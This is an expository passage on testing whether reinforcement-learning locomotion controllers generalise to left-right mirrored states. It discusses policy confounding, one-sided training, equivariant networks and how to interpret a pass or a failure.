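The main comparisons differ in what they measured, how closely the two situations mirrored each other, and whether the controller's training covered both sides.

| Evidence | Practised on both sides? | Were the situations mirror images? | What differed between the sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PhoneBot* | Yes | Yes, for a symmetric starting pose | Joint angles |
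| Nie and colleagues, action gap | Yes | The observations were | The controller's next action |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Nearly | Time needed to kick |
| De Vries, one-sided training | No | Yes, for a symmetric starting pose | Success: 55.58 against 15.28 per cent |
| Zhuang and colleagues, real arm | No | The toy and bin were, the arm was not | Success: 83.3 against 0 per cent |

The two large drops in success occurred in controllers that had practised on only one side. Controllers that had practised on both sides developed uneven gaits, unequal actions and a preference for one foot, but the comparisons in the table don't show them failing on one side. The quadruped that fell under a sideways pull may be an exception, depending on the position of its legs.

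These studies also aimed to improve training, so their tests mainly measure whether a symmetric method helps. One average per method is enough for that, but a tester needs separate results for the two sides of the same controller, and preferably for matched pairs of states.

None of these experiments tested a controller by mirroring the full state partway through a successful run and letting the same controller continue. It is therefore still unknown how often an ordinary walking controller would fall in such a test.

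Takeover experiments by Lan and colleagues give some idea of what to expect, because if the usual starts are symmetric, starting π in M(s) is like having it take over from the mirrored controller πᴹ. Their humanoids often fell after taking over from others with a different upper-body posture. A humanoid that always runs with its torso twisted to the left would face a similar problem in the mirrored state, where its torso would be twisted to the right. For a humanoid that runs with a straight torso and even steps, the mirrored state would be much closer to the states it usually visits.

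## What a failure says about generalisation

Suppose a humanoid regularly keeps running from a state s but regularly falls from its mirror image M(s). Getting from this result to a claim about what the controller has learned takes five statements:

1. The mirrored state is as solvable as the original.
2. The controller succeeds from the original state.
3. The same controller fails from the mirrored state.
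4. Therefore the controller does worse in the mirrored state than it could.
5. Therefore what it learned is tied to the states it visited, and isn't a general rule for controlling the body.

The fourth statement follows from the first three, because the return gap is a lower bound on the controller's shortfall. Anyone who rejects the fourth has to reject one of the first three, for example by showing that one foot has less grip than the other. If the mirrored controller succeeds from M(s), most objections of that kind fail.

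The fifth statement is an inferred explanation, and other explanations could account for the same fall. It also depends on how often the controller fails. A single avoidable fall proves that the controller can't handle every controllable state, but hardly any learned controller could. Falls that start from 2 per cent of the mirrored states suggest a few gaps in a broad skill, while falls from 80 per cent suggest that the skill hardly extends to the other side.

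### How a controller becomes tied to its usual path

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a mechanism that would make the fifth statement true. In one maze, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The signal then disappears, but the agent can remember it. Once the agent always takes the upper path for green and the lower path for purple, its location reveals the colour, so the agent no longer needs to remember the signal.

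Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO and then added ice that pushed them from one path to the other. The agents could no longer choose the correct goal, although the original maze also allowed them to switch paths.

They call this effect policy confounding. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state that the network uses. The policy confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

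or if the same mismatch occurs in the transitions. The left side is the reward in the states that the controller visits. On the right, "do" means that an experimenter sets Φ(s) directly and considers every state that shares it, visited or not. An agent that walks to the green goal by its usual path always earns 1, but an agent placed there may earn 1 or −1, depending on the signal. A mirrored-state test is also an intervention of this kind.

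A runner could learn similar habits. In a steady gait, the walker's 17 observed numbers repeat together, so a few of them nearly determine the rest. A controller might ignore the right knee because the left hip's angle and speed indicate where that knee is. If the gait is lopsided, this relation no longer holds in the mirrored state, and the controller acts as if the knee were somewhere it isn't. Suau and colleagues regard the posture problem in Lan's takeover tests as a case of policy confounding. Their experiments used only three small grid worlds, and they leave open how strong the effect is in realistic tasks.

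In all three grid worlds, PPO's return in the altered version rose early in training, then fell as the agent settled on one path. A tester can look for the same pattern by running the mirrored-state test on versions of the controller saved during training. If the pass rate rises then falls while the ordinary return keeps improving, the controller had a broader skill and lost it. If the pass rate was never high, the controller probably never had the skill.

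More varied experience helped. DQN still did well in the altered mazes when it learned from its last 100,000 steps, but got worse when it kept only the last 10,000. Replacing a fifth of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the icy maze, but wasn't enough in a corridor where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door.

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) later showed that the advantage, which PPO already uses, works against these habits. Suppose a network can't tell apart two states that make up 90 and 10 per cent of its visits, and its usual action is worth 1 in the common state and 0 in the rare one. Subtracting the average value, 0.9, gives an advantage of 0.1 in the common state and −0.9 in the rare one. Multiplying each advantage by how often its state occurs gives 0.09 in favour of the action and 0.09 against it, so the two states count equally. Without subtracting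 the average, the common state would contribute 0.9 and the rare one nothing.

PPO failed in the 2023 experiments even though it used advantages, so this correction isn't always enough. Suau finds that the batch size and how a program normalises the advantages also affect what the network learns. And if a mirrored state never occurs in training, the advantage has nothing to amplify.

### Too little practice on the other side

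The controller may never have trained on that side. This explanation is compatible with the fifth statement, since a skill that needs separate practice on each side is tied to the states in which the controller practised. But it attributes the failure to the training data rather than the learning method.

To test whether lack of practice caused the failure, a researcher can train a new controller with the same algorithm, network and number of steps, but start half the runs from mirrored states. If the new controller doesn't fall from those states, more practice was enough to fix the problem. If the original controller had often visited states close to M(s) and still fell, lack of practice is an unlikely cause.

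The remedy is to train from a wider range of states. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting each training run with a phase of pure exploration, which ignores the reward. After a random number of steps, the ordinary controller takes over from the state reached and learns only from what happens next.

In the 2026 version of this work, Weltevrede and colleagues tested Explore-Go in a grid of four connected rooms. The agents trained on 200 arrangements of starting place, goal and doorways, then faced 200 others with combinations of goal and doorways they had never seen. Explore-Go improved performance in the new arrangements with both DQN and PPO, although the agents didn't train on the exploration steps. It also helped in a first-person game in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

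More exploration didn't always lead to better generalisation. A competing method that explored throughout training tried a larger share of the possible states and actions, yet it predicted returns less accurately and did worse in the new arrangements. An exploring agent often enters a state and then takes actions that its ordinary controller wouldn't choose, so the return the controller would have earned there has to be estimated. With Explore-Go, the ordinary controller continues from the new state, so its return can be measured. Weltevrede and colleagues caution that their results don't fully isolate this trade-off.

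Most of their tasks involve reaching a particular state, and none involves a walking robot. A humanoid exploring at random would probably fall long before it reached a mirrored stride, so mirrored states from successful runs would be better starting points.

The 2024 paper suggests that training on more states encourages a controller to become invariant to symmetries such as a change of background colour. Mirroring also differs from this main example, because a controller can ignore the background colour but would perform worse if it ignored which leg is in front.

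### Inputs that the network treats as unrelated

An ordinary network receives the left and right knee angles as two inputs, with nothing to mark them as a pair. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) show in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that reordering the inputs in the same way throughout the training and test data does not change the predictions of a fully connected network trained by standard methods, apart from the effects of its random initial weights. With Adam, a common training algorithm, the same is true of flipping the signs of some inputs.

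A left-right reflection consists of exactly these operations. There are about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ ways to order the walker's 17 observed numbers, and exchanging the legs is only one of them. Before training, the network treats swapping the two knees no differently from swapping the left knee with the height of the torso. Unless the data single out the reflection, nothing makes a skill learned on one side transfer to the other. The theorem covers learning from a fixed set of examples. A controller collects its own, but its network has no more information about which inputs belong together.

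A network trained on examples of a symmetry in some situations may still fail to apply it in others. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, trained three types of image classifier on handwritten digits rotated in steps of 45 degrees. The training images included nine of the digits at every angle, but never the tenth upright. The classifiers were much less accurate on the missing upright digits than on other new images, and training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help.

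The classifiers did better when the rotations were closer together. Perin and Deny explain this with a theory that treats networks as infinitely wide. In this theory, a network can generalise to a missing view if it was trained on views very close to it and the classes are distinct enough. Reflection has no intermediate views, and a pose may be far from its mirror image unless it is nearly symmetric, so reflection is an unfavourable case for an ordinary network.

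A researcher can distinguish this explanation from lack of practice by training an ordinary network and an equivariant one on the same one-sided task. If only the equivariant network succeeds on the other side, the one-sided experience was enough and the ordinary network did not generalise from it. De Vries's one-sided kicking experiment fits this pattern, though with only one training run for each network.

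In another experiment, a robot could practise walking in both directions but kicking only to the left. If it then failed to kick to the right, its experience with the symmetry in walking would not have transferred to kicking.

A controller may fail because its training never included the symmetry, but the failure still shows that its skill is narrow. The test is of the finished controller, however it was trained. The remedy is to build the symmetry into training with mirrored data, a penalty on the action gap or an equivariant network.

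### One-sidedness that does no harm

A controller can fall when started from M(s) and still be the best possible for its training task. The training objective is the expected return from the usual starting states. If the controller never reaches M(s) from those states, its action there doesn't affect that return. For example, a robot that only runs anticlockwise gains nothing from learning to run clockwise. Suau and colleagues point out that habits can be an advantage when memory, computation or data are limited.

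The fourth statement still holds, because the controller does worse from M(s) than it could. These points only affect whether that shortfall matters.

A tester can simulate the conditions of use, including pushes, slips and unusual starts, and count how often the robot gets close to the mirrored states. If this happens in one run out of 1,000, and the robot falls from 20 per cent of those states, the weakness causes about one fall in every 5,000 runs. A football robot that finds the ball on its weaker side in half its runs, and falls in 20 per cent of those, would fall in one run out of ten.

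The tester can also check whether one-sidedness has a benefit by training another controller on both sides and comparing the two on the usual side. If the two-sided controller does worse there, the designer faces a trade-off. De Vries's one-sided experiment showed little sign of a trade-off, since the equivariant and ordinary controllers did almost equally well on the practised side.

If the mirrored states never occur in use and covering them would reduce performance, it may be sensible to leave the controller alone and record the limitation, because anyone who later wants the robot to run clockwise will need to know about it.

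### Weakness in every unfamiliar state

A controller may also fall from M(s) merely because M(s) is far from the states it usually visits. If an SAC humanoid fell from 38 per cent of its mirrored states, the same rate as in takeovers from other SAC controllers, the result would give no reason to suspect a problem specific to left and right. It would still support the fifth statement, because a controller that fails in any state it hasn't visited is very closely tied to its usual states.

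Separating the two requires states that are equally unfamiliar but not mirrored. One measure of how unfamiliar a state x is uses its distance from the nearest visited state v:

d(x) = the smallest √(Σ ((xᵢ − vᵢ)/σᵢ)²) over all visited states v

Here σᵢ is the normal spread of the i-th number in the state, so metres and radians count on a similar scale. For each mirrored state, the tester chooses a state at about the same distance from another controller's successful run.

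| Falls from mirrored states | Falls from matched states | Likely explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Many | General weakness away from the usual path | Wider starting states |
| Many | Few | A weakness on one side | Symmetry in training |
| Few | Many | Both sides work, but only in the controller's own style | Wider starting states |

The matching is imperfect because two states at the same distance can differ in difficulty. A small change at the ankle may matter more than a large one at the elbow.

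Reflecting the other controller's states as well avoids this problem. If t is one of these states, t and its mirror image M(t) are equally solvable. The tester can select pairs in which both states are about equally far from anything the tested controller has visited. If that controller consistently falls more often when, say, the left leg is in front, neither difficulty nor measured distance can explain the difference, and the remaining explanation is a weakness on that side.

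### What the networks encode

A researcher can look inside the network instead of watching the robot fall. Halvagal and colleagues trained DQN and PPO on pictures of a maze with six two-way choices on the way to the goal. The two networks had the same structure up to the output layers. They recorded each unit's activity in every state, subtracted its average over all states, and compared pairs of states by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activity patterns point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

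In DQN, states that were equivalent under the maze's symmetries had similar patterns, while states that merely shared a best action did not. In PPO, the reverse was true. Equivalent states have the same value, so training a network to predict values favours similar representations for them. Training it to choose actions is more likely to group states by action.

DQN also learns from old experience, while PPO uses only fresh runs, so the difference might have come from the data. Halvagal and colleagues therefore trained a third method, SARSA, which predicts values like DQN but learns from its current behaviour like PPO. In a smaller maze, SARSA represented equivalent states alike, as DQN did. This suggests the learning objective matters more than the source of the data.

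The pattern was less clear for the cart-pole and Pong. For the cart-pole, Halvagal and colleagues compared 500 random states with their mirror images. DQN and PPO both grouped states by action, but only DQN represented mirrored states as more similar than random pairs. For Pong, they reflected the states from top to bottom. DQN represented mirrored states as only slightly more similar than random pairs, and PPO showed no such effect. PPO grouped states by action only in its last layers.

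#### Unlike patterns and good behaviour

Both networks solved the maze, so PPO's dissimilar patterns for equivalent states didn't prevent it from acting well. The small equivariant network described earlier shows why. It always gives exactly the mirrored action in a mirrored state, even though its hidden patterns for the two states can be dissimilar. Its two hidden units had the values 1.1 and 0 in one state, and 0 and 1.1 in the mirrored one, so the patterns have a cosine similarity of 0. Subtracting their average gives (0.55, −0.55) and (−0.55, 0.55), which have a similarity of −1.

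Identical patterns would be a problem because they would force the output layer to produce the same action in both states. A better check for equivariance would be whether one fixed rule turns the pattern for s into the pattern for M(s). In the small network, this rule swaps the two units. Halvagal and colleagues suggest searching for a linear rule of this kind but leave it for future work.

Halvagal and colleagues also examined whether the difference in representation affects later learning. DQN's average score in Breakout rose from 4.15 to 5.45 when it trained on Space Invaders first, while PPO's barely changed. Both games have a left-right symmetry. In Pong, where the symmetry is top to bottom, DQN's average score fell from 11.78 to 5.89 after the same initial training. These averages are over three runs, and the researchers describe the link between representation and transfer as a correlation.

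Testing DQN, PPO and SARSA on mirrored states would connect this work with research on policy confounding. Both give reasons to expect DQN to do better than PPO, one because of DQN's objective and the other because of its varied experience. SARSA shares DQN's objective but not its varied experience. If SARSA passed as often as DQN, the objective would be the likely cause of DQN's advantage. If it failed as often as PPO, the likely cause would be the varied experience.

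### What a pass shows

An equivariant network passes by construction, however poor it is. Testing it can expose a mistake in the code or the reflection map, but passing is not evidence that training taught it anything about the body.

A controller trained on mirrored data learns the symmetry from examples, and what it learns may not extend far beyond the states in that data. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) found a similar limit in image classifiers trained on transformed copies of their images. The classifiers labelled transformed images accurately, but the raw scores behind their decisions still changed considerably when the images were transformed. Classifiers trained with a penalty on such changes came close to networks with the symmetry built in.

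Perin and Deny cite results showing that if the training data contain every transformed copy, the average of many separately trained networks is equivariant even for unfamiliar inputs. But a robot usually runs a single network, and these results don't guarantee that one network is equivariant for such inputs. For a controller trained on mirrored data, pairs t and M(t) from other controllers' runs are therefore a harder test than reflections of its own states.

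The result is most informative when the controller was never trained for symmetry and the mirrored state is far from its usual states. Suppose a tester thinks a controller is equally likely to be general or tied to its usual path, and expects a general controller to pass 95 per cent of the time. The table shows the probability that the controller is general, given one test result.

| Mirrored state | Pass rate expected of a tied controller | Probability of "general" after a pass | After a failure |
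|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the usual states | 30% | 76% | 7% |
| Close to the usual states | 90% | 51% | 33% |

If a robot has an even gait, a pass is weak evidence of generalisation because the robot's mirrored states are close to its usual ones. The expected pass rates illustrate this, but they are invented.

A controller that passes the test even in a distant state may still have learned a separate skill for each side rather than one rule for both. To find out, a researcher could train the controller further on one side only, for example to kick a heavier ball with its left foot, and then test the mirrored kick with its right. If the right foot improves too, the two sides share at least part of what the controller learned.
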